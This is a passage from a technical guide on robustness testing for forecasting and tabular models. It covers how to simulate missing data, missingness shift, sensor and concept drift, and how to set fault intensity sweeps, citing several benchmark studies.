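For outages that average six hours and cover 5% of the time, $b$ is 1/6 and $a$ is about 0.0088. In a two-week input of 336 hours, these outages remove about 17 readings on average, in roughly three gaps. Deleting each reading independently with probability 0.05 also removes about 17, but nearly all of them are single hours with a valid reading on either side. Cleaning code can fill those easily, so the two tests could give very different results at the same missing rate.

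The tester chooses the length of a gap separately from the reason for it. If $a$ is constant, the outages start completely at random. If $a$ rises in freezing weather, they are MAR, and if it rises with the load on the meter, they are MNAR. To simulate an outage that affects every meter, the tester makes one set of draws and applies it to all channels. For an important case, such as a gap covering the final six hours before the forecast, setting the start and length by hand is simpler.

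### When a missing value looks like a zero

Some systems record a missing value as zero, as in the earlier example of missing ages. This error is harder to notice in a column where zero is a plausible value.

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a regional healthcare provider's data on 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19. Only 40.5% had a record of vaccination, although public figures put the true share in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably received the vaccine at a pharmacy or a stadium, and the provider had no record of it. Its data therefore did not distinguish people who were unvaccinated from people whose vaccination status was unknown.

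To simulate this fault, Zhou and colleagues multiply each value by a random 0 or 1:

$$\tilde{X} = X \odot \xi, \qquad \xi_j \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Here $\tilde{X}$ is the record the model receives, and $\xi_j = 0$ replaces the value in column $j$ with zero. The deleted values need to stay unmarked, because the lack of a marker is part of the fault.

Unmarked zeros can do great damage. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples, with numbers filled in, uses two input columns that partly cancel each other. Let

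$$x_2 = -3x_1 + u, \qquad y = 3x_1 + x_2 + e,$$

where $x_1$, $u$ and $e$ are independent random numbers with variance 1. A linear model trained on complete data learns the weights 3 and 1. Then $x_1$ starts to arrive as zero in every record. The model loses the term $3x_1$, which has variance 9, and its mean squared error rises from 1 to 10. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $y = u + e$, so a forecaster that always predicted the average would have an error of only 2. The model is now five times worse than no model at all.

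Zeros can also disappear. If the hospital adds a question about vaccination to its intake form, many false zeros suddenly become ones. In *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026) tested both adding and removing zeros in six datasets of gut bacteria, where a zero can mean that a species is absent or that the laboratory failed to detect it. They left the values for the species most useful for diagnosis unchanged.

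Replacing zeros with other values did the most harm. It lowered the AUC of one model, TabDPT, by as much as 0.32, yet turning more values into zeros raised it by as much as 0.20. Another model, ContextTab, lost up to 0.12 when zeros were added. Testing one direction is therefore of little use for predicting the effect of the other. The losses from replacing zeros may be exaggerated, because the replacements came from the full range of values seen for each species, whereas a species that a laboratory overlooks is probably present only in traces, as Perciballi and colleagues acknowledge.

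### When the pattern of gaps changes

The data used to train a predictor may have a different pattern of missing values from the data it receives in use. Zhou and colleagues call this missingness shift. The underlying inputs and outcomes keep the same distribution, but the mechanism that hides values changes.

Deleting values only from the test data creates a missingness shift. If the training data had no gaps and the test deletes 30% of the readings, the missing rate rises from 0% to 30%. If 30% of the training readings had also been missing, the rate would not change. The test report should therefore give the rate and likely mechanism of missingness in both the training and test data.

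The shift is especially harmful when the model has learned to use missingness as a predictor. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of a model that estimates the risk of severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes anticoagulants. Badly injured patients often cannot answer the question, so a missing answer suggests a severe injury.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a severe injury, and a field in their records is blank for 60 of those 100 and for 45 of the other 900. Of the 105 patients with a blank field, 60 (57%) have a severe injury. If a software fault then blanks the field for everyone, the true risk given a blank field falls to 10%, but a model that relies on the old pattern still predicts 57%.

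Catoire and colleagues conclude that using the fact that a value is missing as a clue improves accuracy as long as the mechanism that makes values missing stays the same, and that a shift in the mechanism can cancel the gain. Such a shift doesn't affect a correct predictor that uses only the visible values. The cause of the missing values therefore matters when simulating them. Blanking fields at random imitates the software fault fairly well, but it is a poor imitation of a busy night with more unconscious patients, because the blanks would still carry information.

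### Two experiments on missingness shift

Shades-of-Null, a test suite by Khan and colleagues, covers ten missing-data scenarios. Three use the same missingness mechanism in training and testing, six use different mechanisms, and one mixes all three mechanisms in equal parts. The researchers started from complete data because they knew of no datasets with real gaps and a documented mechanism. They combined 15 ways of handling missing values with six types of model on seven datasets, in 29,736 runs.

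No method was best in every case. Dropping incomplete records was usually the weakest, and on the small diabetes dataset it lowered F1 by as much as 0.1 under MNAR. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Two methods designed for MNAR data did no better under MNAR than the leading general methods.

The missingness rate in the test data affected F1 more than the rate in the training data. When half the training records had missing values, F1 fell by only about 5% for most methods on the diabetes data. F1 fell faster as the test rate rose, most steeply when values were missing not at random (MNAR). But F1 stayed stable under changes in both rate and mechanism with MissForest, which fills each gap using decision trees trained on the other columns.

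Its fairness was less stable. Khan and colleagues measured the difference between men and women in the share of positive cases the model correctly identified. With MCAR training data, MissForest kept this difference close to its clean-data level when the training and test missingness rates matched, and increased it when they did not. With MAR training data, the reverse happened. Because F1 can stay steady while results for particular groups change, a tester who cares about those groups has to measure their results under each condition.

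Salvador and colleagues looked more closely at mismatched conditions, using 36 tabular datasets of 350 to 7,000 records. They compared five standard ways of filling in missing values with their own method, which starts from a standard fill and adjusts it to improve the final classification. Their main measure was the recovery ratio, the accuracy with missing data divided by the accuracy with complete data.

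When the missing rate differed between training and testing, the new method had an average recovery ratio of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the best standard method. When the mechanism differed, the figures were 0.84 and 0.72. The individual results behind these averages were sharply split. The table compares the new method with whichever standard method did best on the test data in each case.

| Training data | Test data | Average difference in accuracy | Cases in which the new method won |
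|---|---|---|---|
| 10% missing | 30% missing | −0.015 | 25% |
| 10% missing | 50% missing | +0.124 | 74% |
| 10% missing | 70% missing | +0.087 | 67% |
| 30% missing | 10% missing | −0.015 | 26% |
| 30% missing | 50% missing | +0.143 | 82% |
| 30% missing | 70% missing | +0.106 | 82% |
| MCAR | MAR | −0.013 | 24% |
| MCAR | MNAR | +0.178 | 80% |
| MAR | MCAR | −0.025 | 24% |
| MAR | MNAR | +0.154 | 78% |
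| MNAR | MCAR | +0.135 | 80% |
| MNAR | MAR | −0.027 | 23% |

Salvador and colleagues attribute the gains in the upper half to the size of the increase in missing values, but size cannot be the whole explanation. The final level seems to matter too, since increases from 10% to 30% and from 30% to 50% are the same size but had opposite results.

When training and test conditions matched, the new method's recovery ratio across a larger set of 98 datasets was 0.893, compared with 0.890 for simple mean filling, so a test without a mismatch would have found almost no difference. The reason for the advantage under mismatch is less certain, because the new method also hides extra values at random during training, which may account for some of the gain. Each dataset had only one random split, so the small losses in the table mean little, but luck is unlikely to explain average gains above 0.1 across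 dozens of datasets.

Both studies found that accurately filling in missing values was a poor guide to accurate prediction. In Salvador and colleagues' results, methods' ranks on filling error and classification accuracy had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.32. The fault test should therefore score the predictor's final output, even when the purpose is to choose a filling method.

### Four kinds of drift

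With drift, the values are present but something about them has changed. There are four kinds to distinguish, because each needs its own method of producing test data. $X$ stands for the inputs and $Y$ for the outcome.

| Kind of drift | What changes | How to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | The readings, while the true values stay the same | Add an offset or multiply by a gain |
| Change in the inputs (covariate shift) | $P(X)$, while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same | Resample or reweight recorded cases by their inputs |
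| Change in outcome frequencies (label shift) | $P(Y)$, while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same | Resample or reweight recorded cases by their outcomes |
| Change in the relation between input and outcome (concept drift) | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Use later or foreign data with their own outcomes, or a simulator |

For sensor drift, the operator is

$$x'_t = g\,x_t + o_t,$$

where $g$ is the gain and $o_t$ the offset at time $t$. A meter that reads 3% high has a gain of 1.03. The offset can grow over time, but a constant is often good enough. A thermometer that gains 2 degrees a year changes by less than 0.1 degrees during a two-week input, so the forecaster effectively sees a fixed error.

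A change in the inputs can be simulated by reweighting the test data, without editing any values. Suppose 80 of 100 test days are mild and 20 are cold, and the utility wants to know how the forecaster would do if half the days were cold. Each type of day gets a weight equal to its new share divided by its old share, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for mild days and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for cold ones. If the error is 2 on mild days and 6 on cold days, the average error rises from 2.8 to 4.0. Resampling has the same effect by drawing cold days more often.

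This method cannot create a day colder than any on record, and it relies heavily on a few cases. A common measure of how many equally weighted cases would give the same precision is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each case. By this measure, the 100 days here give only as much precision as 64 equally weighted days.

A change in outcome frequencies can be simulated the same way, with weights based on the outcome. If defaults rise from 5% of loans to 10%, each defaulted loan gets a weight of 2 and each repaid loan a weight of about 0.95. The measured effect depends on the score used. The accuracy of a model that catches 60% of defaults and correctly clears 95% of repaid loans would fall from 93.3% to 91.5%. Its AUC would not change, because AUC compares defaulted loans with repaid ones and does not depend on how many there are of each.

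For a change in the relation, the tester needs new outcomes, and no editing of old inputs will supply them. One source is later data, or data from another region, with outcomes recorded there. The other is a simulator. A very simple one for the utility might set the load at

$$40 + k\,(15 - T)$$

megawatts on days when the temperature $T$ is below 15 degrees. With gas heating, $k$ is 0.5, and once most homes have heat pumps, it is 1.5. At 5 degrees the load goes from 45 to 55. The tester can run both versions with identical weather, so that nothing else differs.

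A simulator can also show the lowest error any predictor could achieve. Catoire and colleagues did this for missing data. They kept the relation between two inputs and an outcome fixed, applied five missingness mechanisms at rates from 0% to 70%, and compared each method with the theoretical best. However, a simulator's formula may be wrong. For example, real heat pumps also change the times at which people use electricity, an effect the formula above does not include.

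### The same input can have two correct answers

Suppose heat pumps are already common, so $k$ is 1.5, and the forecaster has learned the relation perfectly. It is 3 degrees outside, and the load will be 58 megawatts. Now the thermometer shows 5. Either it reads 2 degrees high, or the day is 2 degrees warmer.

| | True temperature | Reading | Correct forecast | Forecast from the reading | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
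| Thermometer reads 2 degrees high | 3 | 5 | 58 | 55 | −3 |
| Day is 2 degrees warmer | 5 | 5 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

The forecaster receives the same number in both cases, so it gives the same forecast, which is wrong in one case and right in the other. A forecaster that stayed at 58 despite the rise would have the opposite results. No predictor can be right in both cases from this reading alone, though a second thermometer nearby could distinguish them.

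The tester should state whether a simulated change affects the world or only how it is recorded. The original outcome still applies if only the recording changes, but if the world changes, the model should be scored against the new outcome.

A tester can easily break this rule by adding 2 degrees to every temperature, keeping the original loads as the correct answers, and calling the result a warm-weather test. Because the loads stay the same, the test simulates a faulty thermometer. It penalises a forecaster for responding correctly to warmth, while one that ignored temperature would appear perfectly robust. TS-Fault also keeps the target fixed, so its scores measure how well models handle recording faults.

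Real recordings can lead to the opposite mistake. If the utility's load meter has gradually drifted to 3% high, the loads it later records as outcomes are also 3% too high, so a forecaster that copies the meter's error would score better than one that corrects it. Injecting the fault into a clean recording avoids this problem because the true load is known.

The rule also applies to tables, as in the example of the hospital's new intake form. The share of patients recorded as vaccinated jumps, so a monitoring system would report a large change in the inputs. But the patients' health has not changed, so the correct prediction for each patient stays the same.

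### What real shifts show

Most benchmarks for tabular models cannot test drift over time. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 datasets from such benchmarks and judged that 53 probably contained drift, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to separate earlier cases from later ones.

They therefore assembled eight datasets with timestamps, from tasks such as predicting loan defaults, house prices and delivery times. They tested models on a random split, where training and test cases come from the same period, and on a time-based split, where the test cases come after the training cases, as they would in real use. The table gives the average percentage improvement over a plain neural network.

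| Method | Random split | Time-based split |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 2.02 | 0.91 |
| TabR, which looks up similar training cases | 0.60 | −2.78 |
| Neural network with longer training on altered data | −0.47 | −1.98 |
| Neural network with richer encoding of numbers | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Ensemble of plain neural networks | 0.28 | 0.67 |

XGBoost leads comfortably with a random split, and TabR beats the plain network. When the data are split by time instead, XGBoost's lead shrinks by more than half and TabR comes last. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that looking up old cases helps less after the data have drifted. This is plausible, but most of the change in TabR's average comes from a single weather dataset. The figures are relative to the plain network, so they show how drift changes the comparison between models but not how much accuracy each model lost.

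In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine large pretrained models that make predictions for a new table without further training. AUC was 0.003 to 0.060 lower on cases from a different group than on cases like the labelled examples given to the model.

| Task | What differed in the new group | Size of the loss |
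|---|---|---|
| Whether a child has raised levels of lead in the blood | Household poverty level | Largest |
| Whether a borrower repays a home-equity loan | Frequency of repayment | Intermediate |
| Whether a person votes | Southern states instead of other US regions | Smallest |

Loza and colleagues used only one dataset for each type of shift, so their evidence cannot support their conclusion that the type of shift was the main factor in how much accuracy the models lost. Poverty may be a harder shift than geography, or the lead dataset may be harder than the voting one. They also say that every model lost accuracy, but their breakdown by training method includes some slightly negative losses, which would be small gains.

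The loan result needs particular caution. A change in the share of borrowers who repaid would not by itself change AUC, so if the loss is real, something else about the borrowers must have differed. The comparison group also had only 278 borrowers. At an AUC of about 0.72, even if the two outcomes are equally common, the standard error is roughly 0.03, half the largest loss in the study.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, studied a different lasting change, in which whole columns disappear, as when an operator retires a type of sensor. Their test is a simulation. They took 12 ordinary datasets, removed columns from the test data, and filled each one with its average or most common value from training. The correct answers stayed the same. For tasks with two possible outcomes, accuracy fell by these percentages of its original value:

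| Share of columns removed | XGBoost | CatBoost | Plain neural network | NODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.6 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 21.8 | 10.5 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 60% | 26.1 | 15.5 | 10.7 | 6.1 |
| 80% | 32.8 | 23.8 | 18.5 | 10.9 |
| 100% | 37.5 | 33.2 | 27.1 | 17.9 |

NODE, a neural network modelled on decision trees, looks the most robust of these four, but it ranked 22nd of 24 models on complete data. The last row helps explain the pattern, because with every column removed, all records look identical and a model can only repeat one answer. The loss there measures how much better than a constant guess the model was on complete data, so more accurate models can lose more. CatBoost, another ensemble of decision trees, lost more than NODE at every level but still ranked among the best five models until every column was gone.

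The loss also depended on which columns were missing. Cheng and colleagues removed columns individually, at random, and in order of how strongly they correlated with the outcome. The loss tended to increase with the summed correlations of the missing columns, and the correlation between the two was 0.74. A result for "20% of columns removed" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which columns were removed.

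### Choosing between real and simulated drift

Real drift includes changes that a tester would never think to simulate. Prices, habits, equipment and weather can all change from one winter to the next, and real data records these changes in combinations that actually occur. But the tester cannot make the change twice as strong, or remove one part of it to see which part made the model perform worse. One winter also does not represent all future winters.

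With real drift, clean and faulted runs also can't be compared directly, because the data before and after the change come from different days. The error may rise because the forecasting model is out of date, or because the new days are harder for any model to forecast.

To help separate these explanations, the tester trains a second predictor on part of the new data and compares both predictors on the rest. Cheng and colleagues similarly trained models directly on tables with missing columns to see how much accuracy was still achievable. If the load forecaster's error rises from 4 to 9 after the change, and a forecaster trained on the new data has an error of 8, most of the increase comes from days that are harder to predict. If the new forecaster's error is 4, the increase comes from the old forecaster being out of date.

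Simulation is usually the better choice for sensor drift, because an offset or a gain describes an ageing sensor's behaviour fairly well and the correct answers are already known. For changes in the world, the utility should start by holding its most recent winter out of training and scoring the forecasts against the loads that followed. It can then simulate a switch to heat pumps to test future conditions that are not in any recording. If the two tests rank the forecasters differently, the real winter is probably the better guide to next year, and the simulation is more useful for finding out why a forecaster fails.

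## How strong should each fault be?

A six-hour gap in the meter readings may not harm the forecast, but a six-day gap may ruin it. A test result for missing data therefore means little without the length of the gap. Testers usually run each fault at several strengths, called an intensity sweep, on a scale from 0 (no fault) to 1 (the strongest version in the test). The scale is arbitrary unless the tester defines its values in units such as hours, megawatts or degrees.

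### From a number to a physical fault

The simplest link is a straight line. In SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues give each fault one adjustable parameter $\theta$. At intensity $s$ its value is

$$\theta(s) = \theta_{\min} + s\,(\theta_{\max} - \theta_{\min}),$$

where $\theta_{\min}$ has no effect and $\theta_{\max}$ is the strongest setting in the test. For a gap, $\theta$ is the fraction of the input that is missing and runs from 0 to 0.5. For noise and for a sensor offset, it is a multiple of the channel's standard deviation in the training data, $\sigma$, and runs up to 1 and 0.75 respectively.

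The table applies these settings to the load forecaster, which takes $n = 336$ hours of readings. The table assumes a channel that averages 50 megawatts with $\sigma = 5$.

| Fault | Rule | $s = 0.1$ | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Length is $0.5s(n-1)$ hours, rounded up | 17 hours | 84 hours | 168 hours |
| Noise | $x'_t = x_t + s\sigma z_t$, with $z_t$ drawn from a standard normal distribution | 0.5 MW | 2.5 MW | 5 MW |
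| Offset | $x'_t = x_t + 0.75s\sigma$ | 0.4 MW | 1.9 MW | 3.8 MW |

Writing out the physical values shows whether the scale suits the system. Here a six-hour gap has an intensity of just under 0.04, and every intensity above 0.15 means a gap of more than a day. If the utility's outages usually last a few hours, most of this sweep tests gaps that will rarely occur.

Simulated drift can also have a strength setting, such as the coefficient $k$ in the heat-pump simulator described earlier. Recorded drift has no such setting, and *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) raises the same objection to tests based on real shifts.

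### Setting the top of the scale

Recorded faults are the best guide for testing a particular system. If the longest outage in a utility's log lasted 40 hours, the test might cover outages of up to 60 hours to leave some margin. But logs are short and incomplete, so the next decade may bring a worse fault than any on record.

Windmann and colleagues used published fault sizes as a rough guide for some of their limits. Besides the aerospace figures listed earlier, they drew on a study of sensor networks that injected noise of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times the local standard deviation. They had no such measurements for the timing faults, so they chose strong settings. They say testers can replace all these limits with values from their own system.

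Extreme-value statistics start from the clean series instead of the fault log, and estimate how large its rarest normal readings get. The tester picks a high threshold $u$, finds the share $p$ of readings above it, and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. In the simplest case, those excesses follow an exponential distribution with mean $\beta$, and the level that the series exceeds once in $N$ readings on average is

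$$u + \beta \ln(Np).$$

Suppose 1% of hourly loads exceed 62 megawatts, by 2 megawatts on average. The once-a-year level ($N = 8{,}760$) is then about 71 megawatts. A false reading of 71 is roughly the largest that could pass for a real one, so 71 is a sensible upper limit for testing spikes that get past the data checks.

This kind of calibration suits spikes and level shifts (lasting jumps in the readings), the two faults in TSRBench, a forecasting benchmark by Kim and colleagues. According to *SACQ* (2026), a paper on long-range forecasting, TSRBench controls the severity of these faults and shows that models with one common type of output layer can degrade rapidly. But extremes of the true load are a poor guide to how badly a meter can fail. For example, if a meter switches from megawatts to kilowatts, a reading of 50 becomes 50,000.

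Another option is to measure how much each fault changes the data. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers that base each prediction on named concepts. They took four corruptions from ImageNet-C and designed six of their own, such as dead pixels and missing scan lines. To set the strength of the new ones, they compared clean and damaged versions of 500 images per dataset before running any model.

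They used two measures of similarity. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, depends on the average squared change per pixel. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{mean squared change}),$$

so 25 decibels means a typical change of about 6% of the brightness range and 12 decibels means about 25%. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and equals 1 for identical images. Zhang and colleagues aimed for a PSNR near 25 at the mildest level, and for a PSNR of 12 to 14 with an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40 at the harshest. Some corruptions missed the second target by a wide margin. On ImageNet, the SSIM at the harshest level was 0.67 for a large patch covering part of the image and 0.14 for salt-and-pepper noise.

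Finally, the tester can adopt an existing convention. The best known is ImageNet-C, in which Hendrycks and Dietterich apply 15 types of corruption at five levels each, making 75 damaged versions of the same set of photographs:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
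| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Some corruptions also vary within a level. For example, every foggy image has its own fog cloud. Using conventional levels makes a new result comparable with years of published ones, but "fog, level 3" corresponds to no particular visibility in metres, so an engineer cannot look up how often it occurs.

### Equal intensity is not equal size or equal difficulty

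Dividing by a channel's standard deviation puts all channels on one scale, but the standard deviation reflects how much the measured quantity varies, not how badly the sensor can fail. For example, readings from two identical thermometers might have a standard deviation of 8 degrees outdoors and 1 degree in a control room. At full intensity, the SensorFault-Bench offset would be 6 degrees outdoors and 0.75 degrees indoors. Windmann and colleagues warn that faults of equal intensity may differ in physical size.

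Standardising can also change the fault. Their attenuation fault multiplies standardised readings, which average zero, so it pulls a channel's readings towards their original average. With a factor of 0.5, a load of 58 megawatts on a channel that averages 50 becomes 54. A real meter with a gain of 0.5 would show 29. To imitate such a meter, a tester has to apply the gain before standardising.

Scales also differ between benchmarks. *SynTSBench* (2025), which tests forecasters on artificial signals, sets noise by the signal-to-noise ratio and goes down to −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the power of the signal. The strongest noise in SensorFault-Bench has the same variance as the channel (0 decibels), so it has a tenth of the power relative to the signal.

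Even faults that change the data by similar amounts can differ greatly in difficulty. The table shows results from Zhang and colleagues for one of their classifiers, DCBM, which is right on 70% of clean ImageNet photographs:

| Corruption | Level | PSNR | SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 13.4 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 5 | 11.4 | 0.14 | 18% |
| Large patch | 5 | 11.8 | 0.67 | 47% |
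| JPEG compression | 5 | 24.7 | 0.71 | 24% |
| Fog | 1 | 14.4 | 0.64 | 56% |

By both measures, JPEG compression at level 5 changes the image less than the large patch does, yet accuracy under compression is about half as high. Salt-and-pepper noise changes the image slightly more than Gaussian noise by both measures, but accuracy is higher under it. The mildest fog changes the pixels far more than the harshest compression but lowers accuracy much less.

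*AegisBench* (2026), a test of systems that look for missing people in aerial photographs, has a similar problem. At level 3, its smoke and dust haze leave nearly the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), but one detector found 39.1% of the people under one haze and 5.8% under the other.

One apparent remedy, tuning the faults until each raises a reference model's error by the same amount, makes the test depend on that model's weaknesses. Suppose the reference is a linear forecaster that copies noise into its predictions. Noise of only 0.3 standard deviations might double its error, while a gap might have to last 60 hours to do the same. Every other model would then be tested with faint noise and a very long gap. A model that filters noise well would gain little advantage, and a model with a short memory would look fragile even if the utility never has outages longer than six hours.

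Tuning also hides which fault harms the reference model most, because the model's ratio is 2 for every fault by construction. If someone later replaces the reference model, all the levels change and old results can't be compared with new ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoid both problems by keeping the levels fixed and adjusting for difficulty only in the final score, where they divide by the errors of an older network. Anyone who dislikes the adjustment can still use the raw errors.

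### When intensity changes two things at once

In SensorFault-Bench, a higher intensity makes most faults stronger and also spreads them to more channels. With $m$ continuous channels, the number affected at any intensity above zero is

$$k(s) = 1 + \left\lfloor s\left(\lceil 0.5m \rceil - 1\right)\right\rfloor,$$

where $\lceil\ \rceil$ rounds up and $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ rounds down. The exception is MissingData, which always affects every channel. For a utility with 321 meters, noise behaves like this:

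| Intensity | Noise, in standard deviations | Meters affected | Meters × noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 41 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 121 | 68 |
| 1 | 1 | 161 | 161 |

Doubling the intensity from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the total noise power by eight. Half of that increase would happen with the number of meters fixed, and the other factor of two comes from the extra meters. If a forecaster's error jumps between these levels, the curve alone cannot tell an engineer whether to buy better meters or to prevent faults that hit many meters at once. (The 2025 framework from Windmann and colleagues does not have this problem, because it always damages 10% of the sensors.)

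To see how much the rule matters, Windmann and colleagues repeated the 2026 tests with a fixed share of channels at every intensity, first 25% and then 50%. The table gives the degradation ratio under each model's worst fault, averaged over the seven models. The averages in the first column come from their published results.

| Dataset | Normal rule | Change with 25% of channels | Change with 50% of channels |
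|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Air Tiantan | 1.36 | −0.102 | +0.148 |
| Penmanshiel WT08 | 1.21 | −0.071 | +0.068 |
| ETTh1 | 1.25 | −0.038 | +0.107 |
| Traffic | 1.40 | −0.037 | +0.088 |

The drop in the second column occurs because the normal rule applies the strongest faults to the most channels, even though it also affects about 25% of channels on average. If the extra error is proportional to total noise power, fixing the share of affected channels at 25% should remove a third of that error, and fixing it at 50% should add a third. For the turbine data, that predicts a change of about 0.07 in each direction, very close to the measured values. The prediction fails on Traffic, where MissingData was the worst fault for most models and the new rule did not change that fault.

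The models' order by degradation ratio stayed nearly the same, and each model's worst fault stayed in the same class (value, timing or availability) on every dataset. The exact worst fault was less stable, and with 50% of channels affected on Traffic, it stayed the same for only two of the seven models.

This check shows that the rankings do not depend much on the rule, but it does not give separate curves for strength and spread. A tester can get those by running every combination of the two. For example, testing three noise levels on 1, 40 and 160 meters takes nine runs per fault.

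### Giving mild faults more weight

SensorFault-Bench draws fault intensities uniformly, so half of its faults are above 0.5. Few real systems are likely to have severe faults that often. Windmann and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with a distribution that puts only a quarter of the draws above 0.5 and lowers the average intensity from 1/2 to 1/3.

The model with the lowest degradation ratio stayed the same on all four datasets, and the worst fault stayed in the same class in 26 of 28 cases. The model with the lowest fault-time error changed on two datasets. The change on the turbine data matters less, because ModernTCN beat GRU by only about 0.001, which is effectively a tie. On Traffic, PatchTST beat ModernTCN by 0.042.

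Giving mild faults more weight also changed some conclusions about remedies. RevIN raised the average worst ratio on the Beijing data by 0.053 under uniform weights but lowered it by 0.016 when mild faults counted more. Five of the 24 average effects the researchers tracked changed sign, though all five were small after the change.

Comparing the two sets of scores also gives a hint of how each model's error grows with fault intensity. If the extra error grew in proportion to intensity, the new weights would reduce it by a third. On Traffic, GRU's extra error under its worst fault fell by 29% (from a ratio of 1.284 to 1.203), so it grows almost in proportion to intensity. Chronos-2's fell by 58% (from 1.911 to 1.382), so most of its extra error comes from the harshest faults.

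### Choosing and checking the levels

With three intensity levels, a tester can see roughly whether the error rises with intensity but cannot locate a sudden failure. Five or six levels are a reasonable start, and the tester can add more wherever the error jumps. If it jumps between 0.4 and 0.6, halving the interval three times narrows the location to a range of 0.025. Drawing a random intensity for each case, as SensorFault-Bench does, gives a good average over the whole scale, but the tester then has to group the results by intensity to see how the error changes.

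Uneven spacing between fault strengths is sometimes better. For gaps, lengths of 1, 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 and 168 hours cover both brief and long outages, whereas eight evenly spaced lengths up to 168 hours would start at 21 hours. Equal steps in a parameter can also have very unequal effects. In SensorFault-Bench's TimeCompress fault, part of the damaged stretch repeats the last reading. Windmann and colleagues found that this part averages 4% of the stretch at intensity 0.25, 20% at 0.5, 53% at 0.75 and 86% at 1.

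Two severity levels sometimes apply the same amount of a fault. In Zhang and colleagues' results, levels 3 and 4 of motion blur in the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C have the same PSNR, SSIM and DCBM accuracy, so an average over the five levels counts that amount of blur twice.

It helps to record the intensity each run achieved, since this can differ from the setting. For example, freezing a meter while the load is flat changes nothing at any setting. For this reason, *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), which deliberately damages the checklists used to grade AI output, plots its results against the achieved share of damage.

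Before trusting a sweep, the tester should check that the inputs become more damaged as intensity rises. If they don't, the fault operator probably has a bug. *AegisBench* checks this on the same 20 images at every level and uses the average damage, because a random fault can affect a single image less at a higher level.

The other is that the model's error rises. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, has a simple rule for this. With $\Delta$ as the loss of performance, it records a violation if

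$$\Delta_{\text{low}} > \Delta_{\text{mid}} \quad \text{or} \quad \Delta_{\text{mid}} > \Delta_{\text{high}}.$$

It also computes the rank correlation between level and loss, which is 1 when the loss rises at every step. In many cases the loss did not rise at every step. Averaged over nine models, frosted-glass blur did the most harm at its lowest level and the least at its highest. This happened on both datasets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

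The design of the test can also make error fall as the fault gets stronger. Windmann and colleagues found in 2025 that removing more time steps sometimes improved a linear model's forecasts of a water-treatment system. They attribute this to the data being periodic. But in their framework, a longer gap also changes which stretch of time the model forecasts, and some stretches may be easier. Forecasting the same stretch and using the same random draws at every fault level removes this problem and much of the noise in the error curve.

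Levels can also be too mild or too harsh to separate the models. *COD10K-C* (2026) tests systems that outline camouflaged animals and objects in photographs, and scores the overlap with the true outline from 0 to 1. Under Gaussian noise, two systems had similar scores at levels 1 and 2. The gap widened at higher levels, but they scored only 0.477 and 0.466 at level 5. Under motion blur at level 5, the same two scored 0.562 and 0.439. Two other systems dropped sharply between levels 3 and 4 of the blur corruptions, which a test that stopped at level 3 would have missed.

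As faults get stronger, every classifier's accuracy eventually falls to about chance, so all models look alike. Zhang and colleagues chose their strongest levels to keep accuracy above chance. A forecasting model's error can keep growing, but further growth hardly matters once the error exceeds that of a simple fallback, such as the average load for that hour and season, because the utility would then do better to ignore the model.

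### The same average can hide different failures

Two models' error curves can cross, and then neither model is more robust at every intensity. Zhang and colleagues tested two of their classifiers, DCBM and LF-CBM, on photographs of birds with randomly deleted pixels. On clean images, DCBM was right 76% of the time and LF-CBM 75%.

| Pixels deleted | 1% | 3% | 7% | 13% | 22% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
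| DCBM | 58% | 41% | 30% | 21% | 14% | 32.8% |
| LF-CBM | 53% | 39% | 31% | 27% | 20% | 34.0% |

DCBM and LF-CBM differ by about one point on average, but DCBM is five points better when 1% of the pixels are missing, and LF-CBM is six points better when 13% or 22% are missing.

The difference can be larger. Here are two invented load forecasters, both with a clean error of 1.5, tested with gaps of increasing length:

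| Intensity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, in hours | 34 | 67 | 101 | 134 | 168 | |
| Error of forecaster A | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Error of forecaster B | 1.6 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

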